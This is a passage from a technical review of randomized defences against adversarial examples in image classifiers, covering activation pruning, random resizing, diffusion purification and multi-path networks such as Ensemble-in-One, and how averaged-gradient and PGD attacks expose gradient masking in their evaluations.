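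An invented example shows how quickly averaging helps. Suppose the slope for one pixel is normally distributed over the draws, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign of the slope. A single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, the mean of ten draws 74%, and the mean of 100 draws 98%. These percentages depend on how much the slope varies between draws and how many draws the attacker averages, not on the number of possible paths.

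*Stochastic Security* (2020) makes the same point from the defender's side. It defines $F(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(T(x))]$, where $T(x)$ is a random transformation of the image and $f$ is a fixed classifier. This average is a deterministic classifier even though $T$ is random, so the attacker again has a fixed target, and only the estimates of it are noisy. But the usual 10 to 30 draws may be too few to estimate $F(x)$ well, and an image that fools a small sample may not fool $F$.

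When a model selects a random path at inference, only that path produces the answer, so the attacker wants to fool as large a share of the paths as possible. Against some mixtures, raising the average loss is a poor way to increase that share.

### Stochastic activation pruning

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) treat defence as a game in which whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. The best strategy in such games is generally random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their defence takes a trained network and randomly sets some of its intermediate outputs, called activations, to zero on every run. If $h_j$ is one activation in a layer, it has the weight

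$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

The software draws $r$ activations with replacement, using these probabilities. It zeroes every activation it never drew and divides each of the others by $1-(1-p_j)^r$, the probability of drawing it at least once. In a layer with $r = 100$, an activation with $p_j = 0.01$ survives 63% of the time and is then multiplied by about 1.58. This scaling keeps the expected value of each activation the same, and large activations nearly always survive, so the method works on a network trained without it.

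Dhillon and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with an iterative attack that already averaged ten draws at each step. They also computed attacks on the unpruned network and used them against the pruned one.

| Perturbation limit (out of 255) | Unpruned network, attacked directly | Pruned network, averaged-gradient attack | Pruned network, attack computed on the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
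| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At a limit of 4, an attacker who ignored the defence did 26 points more damage than one who took account of it, which is close to the second symptom on the list. Dhillon and colleagues explained that iterative attacks on the pruned network needed more computation and were noisier, but this amounts to saying that their attack had poor gradients.

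Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence and reduced its accuracy to 9% at a limit of 0.015 (just under 4/255) and to 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255). Both they and Dhillon used ten draws per step, so the number of draws can't explain the fall from 76.7% to 9%. The later attack ran for 500 steps, whereas Dhillon's took only four at a limit of 4, because each step was one pixel unit. Athalye and colleagues also had to correct a numerical fault before attacking, because the defence divides by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode.

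The fault may also explain why activation pruning seemed to work when other kinds of randomness did not, a question Dhillon and colleagues left open. They had tried several alternatives, including adding noise to weights or activations, and none gave any protection. One alternative pruned weights at random with the same scaling formula. Its divisor depends only on the weights, so the gradient with respect to the image never passes through the unstable division, whereas in activation pruning it does. If that difference was decisive, the defence's apparent success came more from the numerical fault than from randomness.

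### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) randomises the input image and leaves the network unchanged. For a network that takes 299 by 299 pixel images, the method resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 pixel frame and fills the border with zeros. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The defence needs no training and almost no extra computation, and it lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points on images that the networks classified correctly without it.

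The defence was based on the idea that an iterative attack fits a perturbation so closely to one network that slightly shifting or rescaling the image will spoil it. Tests with an attack that did not account for the defence seemed to confirm this. A strong iterative method reduced an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy to 0%, but the defended network was 96.9% accurate on the same images. Combined with an adversarially trained model, the defence came second among 107 teams in the 2017 contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The adversarially trained model alone would have come 56th.

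Xie and colleagues knew that an attacker aware of the defence would do better, so they also tested an attack that targeted a fixed set of patterns at once. It reduced one network's accuracy to 32.8%. They did not try to attack all 12,528 patterns, because they thought it "computationally impossible" and doubted that the search would converge.

Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of random patterns, so they drew new patterns at every step and averaged the gradients. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and every attack produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

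They also counted an attack as successful only if the network mislabelled the image in all ten of ten runs. A perturbation that fools 90% of the patterns would pass that test only about 35% of the time. So the attack was finding perturbations that fooled nearly every pattern, and hiding the pattern until after the attack gave no real protection.

The two defences were among nine in a larger survey of defences accepted at another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Guo and colleagues designed another of the six, which classified random crops of the image, and had called the attacker's ignorance of the random choices "particularly crucial". The adversarial training of Mądry's group withstood the attacks, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

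Later tests of random defences mostly had the same result. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), Sharad, Truong and colleagues defeated three defences that randomise the input, although more randomness forced the attacker to use more steps or larger perturbations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded that randomness rarely helps a defence unless it is used in a principled way, and that random defences are "notoriously difficult to evaluate".

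### When plain PGD is enough

By 2020 the usual explanation was that random defences stop ordinary attacks, and that averaging over random draws makes those attacks work again. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the averaging was necessary. They took the published attack code, used one draw per step, and adjusted only the number and size of the steps.

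| Defence | Gradients per image, with averaging | Success | Gradients per image, without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

Plain PGD was enough in all three cases and needed far fewer gradients. Gao and colleagues explain that PGD averages over the randomness across its steps instead of within each step. Every step uses a new random draw, so after 200 small steps the perturbation reflects 200 draws. Steps in directions peculiar to one draw tend to cancel, while steps in a direction that most draws share add up.

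Averaging within each step did help when the defence was more random. Gao and colleagues tested networks that add Gaussian noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave each attack 1,000 gradients. An attack that took 1,000 steps with one noise draw each produced the attacker's chosen label 34.8% of the time, while one that took 100 steps and averaged ten draws at each succeeded 40.3% of the time.

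In the 2018 results, then, a longer and better-tuned search broke the early defences, which were hardly random enough for attackers to need a special technique for handling randomness. Testing a random defence with 20 steps of PGD, as many designers of such defences have done, is therefore weak evidence that it works. When Dong's group raised the number of steps from 20 to 100, their random-path ResNet-18 lost less than one point of accuracy. That counts somewhat in its favour, but the attacks in the table used between 200 and 1,000 steps.

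### Learning to ignore the randomness

A defender could respond by adding more randomness, but this usually damages clean accuracy, so the defender then trains the network on randomised images. Gao and colleagues argue that the training undoes the defence. Let $t_r$ be the random transformation for draw $r$ and $F$ the classifier. They call the classifier invariant if

$$F(t_r(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every draw } r \text{ and every input } x$$

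Complete invariance applies to attacked images too. If an image $x'$ fools $F$, then $F(t_r(x'))$ is the same wrong label for every $r$, so the transformation gives no protection. Training rarely achieves complete invariance, but it brings the network closer to it.

They prove a version of this in a simple setting. An input is a single number $x$ from one of two equally common classes, $y = -1$ or $y = +1$, and follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1. The classifier returns the sign of $x$. The attacker may move $x$ by up to $\varepsilon = 1$. The defence adds a random number $r$ with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the defended classifier returns the sign of $x + r - k$, where training can adjust the boundary $k$. Setting $k = 1$ corrects for the shift that the defence causes, while $k = 0$ leaves it in place. The defender can also run the classifier many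 times and take a majority vote, which cancels the noise.

According to the theorem, invariance and clean accuracy rise and robust accuracy strictly falls as the defender moves $k$ towards 1 and then adds the vote. Here robust accuracy means the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives the more common measure, the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack.

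| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, $k = 0$ | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, $k = 1$ | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Random shift, $k = 1$, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The last column never changes. The defence seems to raise robustness from 59.4% to 70.4% only because it makes the classifier wrong more often before any attack, which leaves fewer correct answers to lose. By the common measure, there was no gain in this example for training to remove. The tie depends on $\varepsilon = 1$. The noise lowers the last column against a weaker attacker and raises it against a stronger one, because a classifier that is usually wrong does better when it moves closer to guessing.

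Gao and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in real networks. One defence applied up to six random distortions, including blurring, swirling and noise, in random order to images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After the network was trained on distorted images, its clean accuracy rose above 90% and the attack succeeded nearly every time.

The CIFAR-10 results in the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* are less one-sided. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, training on noisy images raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9%, and the success rate of targeted attacks rose from 1.1% to 29.5%. Before this training, the network was hardly better than guessing among ten classes, so the low attack success rate is weak evidence for the defence. Among the trained networks, though, those with more noise still resisted attacks better. Targeted attacks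 succeeded 63.1% of the time at the lowest noise level and 12.3% at the highest, while clean accuracy fell from 83.6% to 56.7%. Either the networks had not completely learned to ignore the noise, or training on noisy images had itself made them more robust.

### From random inputs to random paths

The theorem does not carry over to path selection, which depends on each path having its own damaging directions, as designers of multi-path networks hope. In the theorem's setting, the input is a single number, so the attacker can only push it up or down, and the best direction is the same for every draw. An attack prepared for one draw is therefore also the best attack on all the others.

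The paths also have more freedom to differ than transformed inputs do. A defence that transforms the input relies on one classifier, which can learn to undo or ignore the transformation. In a network with separate copies of each layer, training can make the copies agree on ordinary images without making them fail the same way on attacked ones.

Gao and colleagues accept much of this. In their appendix, they restrict their conclusions to defences that transform the input, though they suspect the findings extend to other random defences because activation pruning failed in the same way. They also recommend sending the input to separate components that attacks do not transfer between, which nearly describes a good multi-path network.

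A weaker form of the argument still holds. Hiding which path is drawn can help only on attacked images where the paths disagree, and training every path on the same labels may leave few of those. Dhillon and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout, an older method that also switches off random activations, were no more robust than ordinary ones. They suspected that the training encourages every random subnetwork to compute much the same function. The results in *DRIFT* are consistent with this, since its filters failed against averaged gradients unless the training penalised similarity.

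### The reply that there is no central model

Wang and colleagues anticipated the charge of gradient masking and ran their averaged-gradient and fixed-path tests to answer it. Their main reply is that random switching, unlike activation pruning, has no central model to attack. Pruning preserves the expected value of every activation, so its central model is the unpruned network, which approximates the average of all the pruned ones.

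This is a good answer to an attacker who switches the randomness off, but a weaker one to the averaged-gradient attack. Any set of paths has an average gradient, and the attack depends on whether that average points in a useful direction. Suppose four paths have gradients of equal length, all at right angles to one another. Their average makes an angle of 60° with each of them, so a small step along it raises the loss on every path, by half as much as a step of the same length along that path's own gradient. With $N$ such paths the fraction falls to $1/\sqrt{N}$, or one thirtieth for 900 paths. Wang's paths share blocks, so their gradients are probably more alike than in this example.

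Wang and colleagues averaged gradients over ten draws because they saw no significant gain from using more. But going from 10 draws to 20 reduces the noise in the mean by only 29%, so a flat result over a short range doesn't show that the attack has reached its limit. Guesmi and Shafique found no plateau for *DRIFT*. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, going from 10 draws to 20 lowered their defence's accuracy by another 6.34 points, and going from 5 to 20 lowered it by about 19. An attacker facing only four filters could compute all four gradients and average them exactly, with less work than 20 random draws.

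Averaging can also make no difference because plain PGD was already adequate, as it was against the early defences. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that averaging was no stronger than PGD against a defence that randomises a network's internal features. The defence's accuracy also held up under 1,000 steps with ten restarts, and gradient-free attacks did less damage than gradient-based ones. Together these checks are more convincing than the averaging test alone, though Popovic's warning about checklists still applies.

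### The diffusion dispute

The same disagreement has continued over a newer random defence, diffusion purification. It adds noise to an image, then cleans the image with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) before an ordinary classifier labels it. The best-known version, DiffPure, appeared in 2022. Gao and colleagues lacked the hardware to test it properly, as attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took them several hours. They expected it to be weaker than reported, noting that its designers had tested it with only 100 PGD steps and 20 to 30 draws.

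Later tests confirmed them. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) traces how estimates of the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack have fallen from the original 70.64%. An averaged-gradient attack that used exact gradients through the whole cleaning process reduced the figure to 46.84%. A further evaluation held the random noise fixed, so that the attacker faced a deterministic system, and found 16.8%.

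Yuezhang and Wei count robustness as genuine only if it remains when the noise is fixed, and attribute the rest to gradient masking that averaging can't remove. They measured how much the random noise changes the direction in which the model moves an image. The directions had a correlation of only 0.22 with different noise on the same image, compared with 0.93 with the same noise on slightly different images. With randomness this strong, the direction an attacker finds by averaging may be far from the best one for the noise the software eventually draws.

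The 30-point gap between 16.8% and 46.84% could still be real protection if the software keeps its random numbers secret. The 16.8% figure is for an attacker who knows the draw in advance, which a white-box attacker ordinarily does not. The gap is masking only if some perturbation fools most of the draws and the attack failed to find it. If each draw has its own damaging perturbations but shares few with the others, even a perfect search before the draw would fail. A failed attack does not show which is the case, but a successful one can, as with the speech system of Pizarro and colleagues, where one perturbation fooled all three number formats.

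## The case for training on many paths and deploying one

If a network uses the same path for every query, the attacker has no random choice of path to average over, so there is no dispute about whether an attack used enough samples. Cai and colleagues use random paths only during training, then keep one path and delete the rest. They argue that randomness at test time makes predictions unstable, adds computation and is partly vulnerable to averaged-gradient attacks. The objection about computation hardly applies to a multi-path network, which runs only one path per query. The other two are serious, and a fixed path would avoid both if it kept most of the robustness.

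It might, if each path learns from the weaknesses of the others during training and keeps what it has learned once they are gone.

### Learning from another network's weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, developed the training method for small sets of separate networks whose outputs are averaged. They started from an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that tend to correlate with the label, and a network learns to use them because they raise its accuracy. A small perturbation can change these patterns. Networks trained separately on the same photographs tend to learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that fools one often fools another. Adversarial training discourages a network from using them, which somewhat lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. Yang's group wanted each network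 to keep using some of these patterns, but different ones from the other networks.

To expose what a network relies on, the researchers take two unrelated training images, say a cat and a ship. They alter the cat image slightly until one of the network's inner layers responds to it much as it does to the ship. A person still sees a cat, but the network will tend to answer "ship". They then train the other networks to label the altered image "cat", and repeat this for each network.

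With three networks trained this way, only 3% to 6% of the successful attacks on one network also fooled another. The figure was 60% to 70% with an earlier method, which trained the networks to spread their scores differently over the wrong classes. Going from three networks to eight raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under transfer attack from 51.0% to 65.0%. But every network trains on images made from all the others, so the training work grows roughly with the square of the number of networks. All eight must also run on each query.

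### How Ensemble-in-One trains its paths

Cai's group replaced the separate networks with paths through a single multi-path network. Training starts with ordinary images and a new random path for each batch, so that every copy of every layer learns something useful. After that, each batch goes through five steps:

1. Pick a layer $l$ at random and draw three paths that differ somewhere in their first $l$ layers.
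2. Take a batch of source images $x_s$ with labels $y_s$, and pair each with an unrelated target image $x_t$.
3. For each path, alter the source images until layer $l$ of that path responds to them as it does to the targets.
4. Train each path to give the source labels to the images made from the other two paths.
5. Add up the gradients from the three paths and update the weights once, because the paths share layers.

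Step 3 solves a small optimisation problem for each image:

$$x'_{i,l} = \arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_d} \big\|f_i^{\,l}(z) - f_i^{\,l}(x_t)\big\|^2$$

Here $f_i^{\,l}(z)$ is the output of layer $l$ when image $z$ goes through path $P_i$. The software runs ten steps of PGD, with $\varepsilon_d$ = 0.07. That is about 18/255, more than twice the usual limit for an attack on CIFAR-10. The full training objective is

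$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_t,y_t),\,(x_s,y_s),\,l}\; \sum_{P_j}\,\sum_{P_i \ne P_j} \ell\big(\theta,\, x'_{i,l},\, y_s;\, P_j\big)$$

The inner sum trains path $P_j$ to correctly label images that expose the weaknesses of every other path, and the outer sum repeats this for every path. The loss doesn't use the target's label $y_t$, because the target only supplies features to imitate. The 524,288 paths form about 275 billion ordered pairs, so each batch uses only a sample of them, the six pairs among its three paths.

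Step 1 requires the two paths to differ somewhere in their first $l$ layers. If they shared all of these layers, they would respond identically at layer $l$, and each path would train on an image that exposed its own weaknesses. A difference in one layer meets this condition, so the two paths may still be nearly the same.

Dong's group, whose networks switch between types of normalisation, also trained each path on attacks computed on another, but still chose paths at random after training. Cai's group instead set every gate at random once, extracted the resulting path and discarded the unused layers. The path can then be fine-tuned on ordinary images, for five rounds by default. This helps because a complete path rarely trains as a unit inside the larger network. Up to about ten rounds raised clean accuracy without lowering robustness. The operator does not have to search for a good path,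 since eight random ones were almost equally robust.

### Results under transfer attack

The main results are for an attacker who does not have the weights. Cai and colleagues made 30 attacked versions of each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). They used three substitute models and two loss functions, with five attack runs for each combination, three of them PGD from different random starts. An image counted as correct only if all 30 attacks failed.

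One experiment added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 0% |
| One network, using images made from its own features | 84.7% | 69.8% |
| Random paths, each using images made from its own features | 87.3% | 70.3% |
| Random paths, each using images made from other paths | 88.3% | 75.4% |

Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 69.8% without any alternative paths. Adding paths that did not learn from one another raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points and robust accuracy by half a point, though the half-point gain is well within the sampling error on 1,000 images. Letting the paths learn from one another raised robust accuracy by another 5.1 points, which is probably a real gain. In total, multi-path training added roughly 5.6 points of robust accuracy and 3.6 of clean accuracy. That is worth having,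 but most of the 75.4% robust accuracy comes from the altered images.

The 2021 preprint by Cai and colleagues gives some evidence on how many paths are useful. Making 7, 14 or all 21 convolutional layers of a ResNet-20 switchable gave 56.6%, 58.7% and 64.1% accuracy under transfer attack at a perturbation limit of 0.03. With all 21 layers switchable, using three copies of each layer instead of two lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 61.6%, perhaps because each copy then got less training. The preprint's best result is 11 points below the published result for much the same method. The published version used a network with two more switchable layers and gave its paths 40 rounds of fine-tuning, so the training recipe may matter about as much as the number of paths.

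The CIFAR-100 test used ten attacked versions of each image. The results below are from the published paper. In the first column, "limit" means the perturbation limit used in training.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Networks run per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, limit 0.03 | 49.6% | 42.4% | 1 |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.01 | 61.6% | 49.7% | 1 |
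| Ensemble-in-One, one path | 65.5% | 51.7% | 1 |
| DVERGE, three networks | 70.4% | 46.4% | 3 |
| Ensemble-in-One, paths from three separate trainings | 69.4% | 54.3% | 3 |

The single path beats adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is higher mostly because it starts from a higher clean accuracy. Under attack, it keeps 79% of its correct answers, while the network trained at the 0.03 limit keeps 85%. A method that gives up a lot of clean accuracy to resist strong attacks will look poor when tested against a fairly weak one. The pattern was similar on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, where the single path had 46.7% clean and 33.7% robust accuracy, compared with 39.5% and 31.4% for the best adversarially trained network.

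Training the CIFAR-10 network took 10.9 hours, compared with 4.2 hours for adversarial training of a single network. DVERGE took 13.5 hours to train three networks and 49.3 hours to train eight, so the time saved is large only against the bigger sets. The single path also takes less compute to run than any of the DVERGE sets.

How well these results hold up depends on the attacker's substitute models. Cai and colleagues used substitutes from the DVERGE tests that had only ordinary training. Yang and colleagues also tried substitutes trained with DVERGE, which an attacker could build without seeing the target's weights. With these substitutes, accuracy at a limit of 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0% for eight networks, and from 51.0% to 23.8% for three. Cai and colleagues have not published a test of this kind for Ensemble-in-One, but its training is so similar to DVERGE's that a comparable fall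 would not be surprising.

### What a white-box attacker can do to one path

A fixed path gives a white-box attacker a single target for PGD. The published paper plots the results of such attacks as curves and reports that the single path did better than every earlier ensemble method. The preprint gives numbers, which can be compared with those from the DVERGE tests. Both groups ran 50 steps of PGD from five random starts on ResNet-20 networks and counted an image as correct only if all five runs failed.

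| CIFAR-10 system | Clean | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.02 | Limit 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-in-One, one path | 89.0% | 52.4% | 18.0% | 3.4% |
| DVERGE, one of eight networks | 87.7% | 27.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| DVERGE, all eight averaged | 91.1% | 56.5% | 26.3% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, three networks averaged | 77.2% | 69.1% | 59.2% | 48.2% |

At a perturbation limit of 0.01, the fixed path is nearly twice as accurate as a single network from the DVERGE set. This is good evidence that training on many paths strengthens each one, because a fixed path's accuracy can't come from the attacker failing to guess a random draw. The eight averaged DVERGE networks do slightly better than the path in these figures, contrary to the published curves, though the later recipe may have closed the gap. By 0.03, close to the usual limit, the path misclassifies almost every input, and adversarial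 training is far more accurate.

The objective partly explains the collapse, because it doesn't train a path to withstand attacks aimed at that path. A path can do well in training by avoiding the patterns that the others rely on while relying on patterns of its own, which a white-box attacker will find. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about DVERGE, which spreads weaknesses across the ensemble without removing them. They rely on adversarial training to defend against white-box attacks.

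Cai and colleagues added adversarial training to their multi-path training, but the result was no better than DVERGE with adversarial training. They suggest that a network learning robust features has less capacity left for diverse fragile ones. Yang's group had found a similar trade-off with three networks. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination gained four points on clean images, scoring 81.4%, and lost four under white-box attack at 0.03, scoring 44.1%. If white-box attacks are the main worry and the operator will keep only one path, it is hard to see what multi-path training adds.

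As an alternative, the preprint proposed deploying the whole network with new random gates for each input, which might make white-box attacks harder but makes accuracy fluctuate by one or two points. The published version drops this proposal and presents the absence of randomness at test time as an advantage. The preprint doesn't report robust accuracy for random-path deployment, and it notes that attacks transferred between paths much more often than between DVERGE's separate networks, so the gain in robustness might have been modest.

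Cai's group says it focuses on transfer attacks because they are more common in practice. This is reasonable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, although a secret model can leak. The argument doesn't apply to someone who publishes the weights or ships them inside a phone. Ensemble-in-One therefore addresses a different threat from the one random-path deployment is meant to address, and its 75.4% should not be compared with white-box results for random paths.

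### Whether randomness in training is enough

A direct test would deploy the same trained multi-path network with one fixed path and with random path selection, and use the best attack against each. Neither version of Ensemble-in-One includes this test. Recent evidence from other kinds of randomness bears on the general claim, but how far it applies to paths is somewhat uncertain.

Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, trained three small image networks on a graphics processor whose voltage they had lowered from 1.031 to as little as 0.806 volts. The lower voltage cut power use by 34% to 39% and introduced randomness by causing occasional small arithmetic errors. They ran the trained networks at normal voltage, so the answers were deterministic and a white-box attacker had exact gradients. Under 100-step PGD, these networks were more accurate than ones trained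 at normal voltage with the same starting weights and settings, after both ordinary and adversarial training.

This is close to a clean test of randomness in training alone, but the gain was noticeably smaller for the largest network, and Omidi's group calls the results preliminary. The gain may also be due to chance. The errors are so small that running a finished network at low voltage barely changes its accuracy, but tiny differences early in training can still lead to quite different final weights, much as a new random seed does. Distinguishing a systematic benefit from luck would take many repeated runs.

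In *Decoherence as Defence and the Magnitude of Noise Regularisation*, Filardo (2026) simulated small quantum classifiers that label network traffic records as normal or hostile, with and without noise in the circuit. He repeated the runs with seven random seeds, and average accuracy under 20-step PGD was 79.0% with noise and 62.4% without. Only the noiseless version fell below 50%, on two of the seeds. Clean accuracy was about two points lower with noise.

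Filardo attributes the gain to training. With the noise on, the output is only about a fifth as sensitive to changes in the input, but PGD uses just the sign of each slope, so shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change the attack. He reasons that the noise must therefore have helped earlier, by moving the boundary between the classes during training. This is plausible, but his noisy classifiers also kept the noise on at inference, and he did not test one trained with noise and run without it. The experiment does show that the gain didn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker, because the simulation computes the exact average over the noise and so leaves no random draw to guess.

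The size of the effect also varied a lot. On a second set of traffic records, the noisy classifier scored 45.2% and the noiseless one 40.9%, but this gap was much smaller than the spread between seeds. An ordinary neural network with adversarial training scored 70.6%.

An experiment on an IBM chip comes closer to separating the effects of randomness in training from those of randomness at inference. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) used a chip that stores weights as electrical conductances, which never exactly match their intended values. To prepare a CIFAR-10 network for these errors, they added noise to its weights during training. The retrained network resisted attacks better than the original even on digital hardware with no noise, so randomness in training helped by itself. It resisted them better still on the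 noisy chip. Two of the three attacks used no gradients, so masked gradients can't account for the whole result.

Some of the noise on such a chip is fixed when the engineer writes the weights, and some changes with every calculation. In simulation, Lammie's group found that attacks succeeded equally often against either kind when the loss of clean accuracy was the same. This suggests that one random draw can protect as well as a fresh draw each time, but the result may not carry over to a fixed path, because the chip's fixed noise is hard to measure. An attacker who has the chip must still estimate its real weights from each layer's inputs and outputs, whereas a white-box attacker already has the weights of a fixed path.

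Diffusion purification, by contrast, depends heavily on the random noise drawn at test time. On CIFAR-10, Yuezhang and Wei measured 59.3% accuracy under an averaged-gradient attack and 23.7% once the noise was fixed, so an operator who fixed the noise to get stable answers could lose up to 36 points. The defence relies on a model trained to remove noise, not to resist attacks, so training contributes less to its robustness.

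Training can also make random selection at inference a stronger defence. In *2-in-1 Accelerator*, training with random precision makes attacks transfer less well between precisions. DVERGE and Ensemble-in-One similarly try to give each network or path different weaknesses. An operator who keeps only one path retains any robustness that path gained but loses the variety, which may have been the greater obstacle for a white-box attacker.

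## How much computation random paths add to an attack

An attacker needs more computation to fool a network that draws a new path for every query than to fool one fixed path. That alone doesn't make random paths a good defence, because the attacker prepares the image offline and can usually just wait if the attack takes 25 times as long. The extra computation is a barrier only if it is more than any attacker could carry out. The defence can also work because no perturbation within the limit fools most of the paths, in which case extra computation won't defeat it.

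### Counting gradients

An attack's computation is usually measured in gradient evaluations. Each evaluation runs an image forward through a path, then works backwards to find the slope for each pixel value. Twenty steps of PGD on a fixed path take 20 evaluations. If the attacker averages over $k$ random draws of the path at each step, the attack takes $20k$ evaluations. Gao and colleagues compare attacks by this product of steps and draws. It can overstate how long an attack takes, because the attacker can compute the draws within a step in parallel but must run the steps one after another.

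Dong and colleagues trained their random-normalisation networks for 200 passes over 50,000 images. In each pass, they computed ten gradients per image for the attack and one more to update the weights. Training therefore took 110 million gradients in total. An attack with 20 steps and 100 draws per step takes 2,000 gradients per image, so attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 20 million, less than a fifth of the number used in training.

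Whether 100 draws are enough depends on how much the paths' slopes vary. Let $\rho$ be the mean slope for one pixel value divided by its standard deviation over the draws. If the slopes are roughly normally distributed, the average of $k$ draws has the correct sign with probability

$$P = \Phi\big(\rho\sqrt{k}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the earlier example $\rho$ was 0.2, which gives 58% for one draw, 84% for 25 and 98% for 100. Adding more paths costs the attacker nothing unless it also lowers $\rho$. Lowering $\rho$ is expensive for the attacker, since the number of draws needed grows with $1/\rho^2$. At $\rho$ = 0.02 the attacker needs 10,000 draws for the same 98%, and 20 steps take 200,000 gradients. Even then, the training budget would cover attacks on 550 images.

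### Small steps can replace averaging

Plain PGD can also average over the draws, because each step uses a new one, but this works well only if the steps are small. The table illustrates this for a single pixel value with $\rho$ = 0.2 and a perturbation limit of 8/255, assuming that the distribution of slopes stays the same as the value moves. At each step the attack moves the value up or down according to the sign of the estimated slope, and projection stops it at the limit. The table gives the average distance moved in the right direction, as a share of the limit.

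| How the attacker uses the gradients | Gradients | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps of 2/255, all on the same draw | 100 | 16% |
| 100 steps of 2/255, a new draw at each step | 100 | 47% |
| 500 steps of 2/255, a new draw at each step | 500 | 47% |
| 500 steps of 0.2/255, a new draw at each step | 500 | 93% |
| 20 steps of 2/255, averaging 25 draws at each step | 500 | 94% |

With steps of 2/255, a pixel can move from its original value to the limit in four steps, so the last few random draws largely determine its final value. Adding more steps of the same size does not help. With steps a tenth as large, the final value depends on many more draws, and the attack does about as well as one that explicitly averages over draws with the same total computation.

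This fits what Gao and colleagues found when they stopped averaging, since they usually reduced the step size too. Against random cropping, they cut it to a hundredth of the original. They also attacked two newer defences, one by Xiao and colleagues and one by Roth and colleagues. The published attack on the first defence averaged 1,000 draws at each of 100 steps, which took 100,000 gradients. Plain PGD succeeded 98.4% of the time with 40,000. Averaging is sometimes just another way to use the same number of gradients. On the second defence, plain PGD succeeded 96.1% of the time with 4,000, exactly as many as the averaged attack had used.

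A flat curve from 20 to 100 steps is weak evidence of robustness if the step size stayed at 2/255, because the attack may have settled on a poor solution that more steps can't improve.

### When paths pull in opposite directions

The formula for $P$ assumes that the slopes, averaged over paths, give the attacker a useful direction. If the slope for a pixel value is +1 on half the paths and −1 on the other half, the mean is zero. No number of draws will help, because moving that value either way helps the attacker on half the paths and hurts on the other half.

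With a 60/40 split, the mean slope is 0.2 and the standard deviation about 0.98, so the attacker needs about as many draws as before to get the sign right. But even a perfect estimate is right for only 60% of the paths. If every pixel value divides the paths into the same two groups, the attack raises the loss on 60% of the paths and lowers it on the rest. If each value divides them differently, the small advantages add up over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the attack raises the loss on practically every path. The increase is only a fifth of that from an attack aimed at a path known in advance, at least while the loss rises linearly.

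More computation gives the attacker a better estimate of the average direction across the paths, but it can't make that direction more damaging. If the paths only add noise around a weakness they all share, the attacker can use more computation to average out the noise.

### How much gradients vary in random switching

Wang and colleagues measured how much the gradient varies between draws in their switching network and in three noise-based defences. They calculated the gradient's standard deviation for each pixel value and averaged the results. The last column gives the share of PGD attacks that failed, averaged over several perturbation limits.

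| CIFAR-10 defence | Gradient spread | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.2% |
| Activation pruning | 0.03 | 29.4% |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 0.23 | 29.6% |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 0.52 | 32.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.64 | 39.9% |
| Random switching, 10 channels per block | 0.74 | 61.0% |
| Random switching, 20 channels per block | 0.79 | 66.7% |
| Random switching, 30 channels per block | 0.80 | 69.7% |

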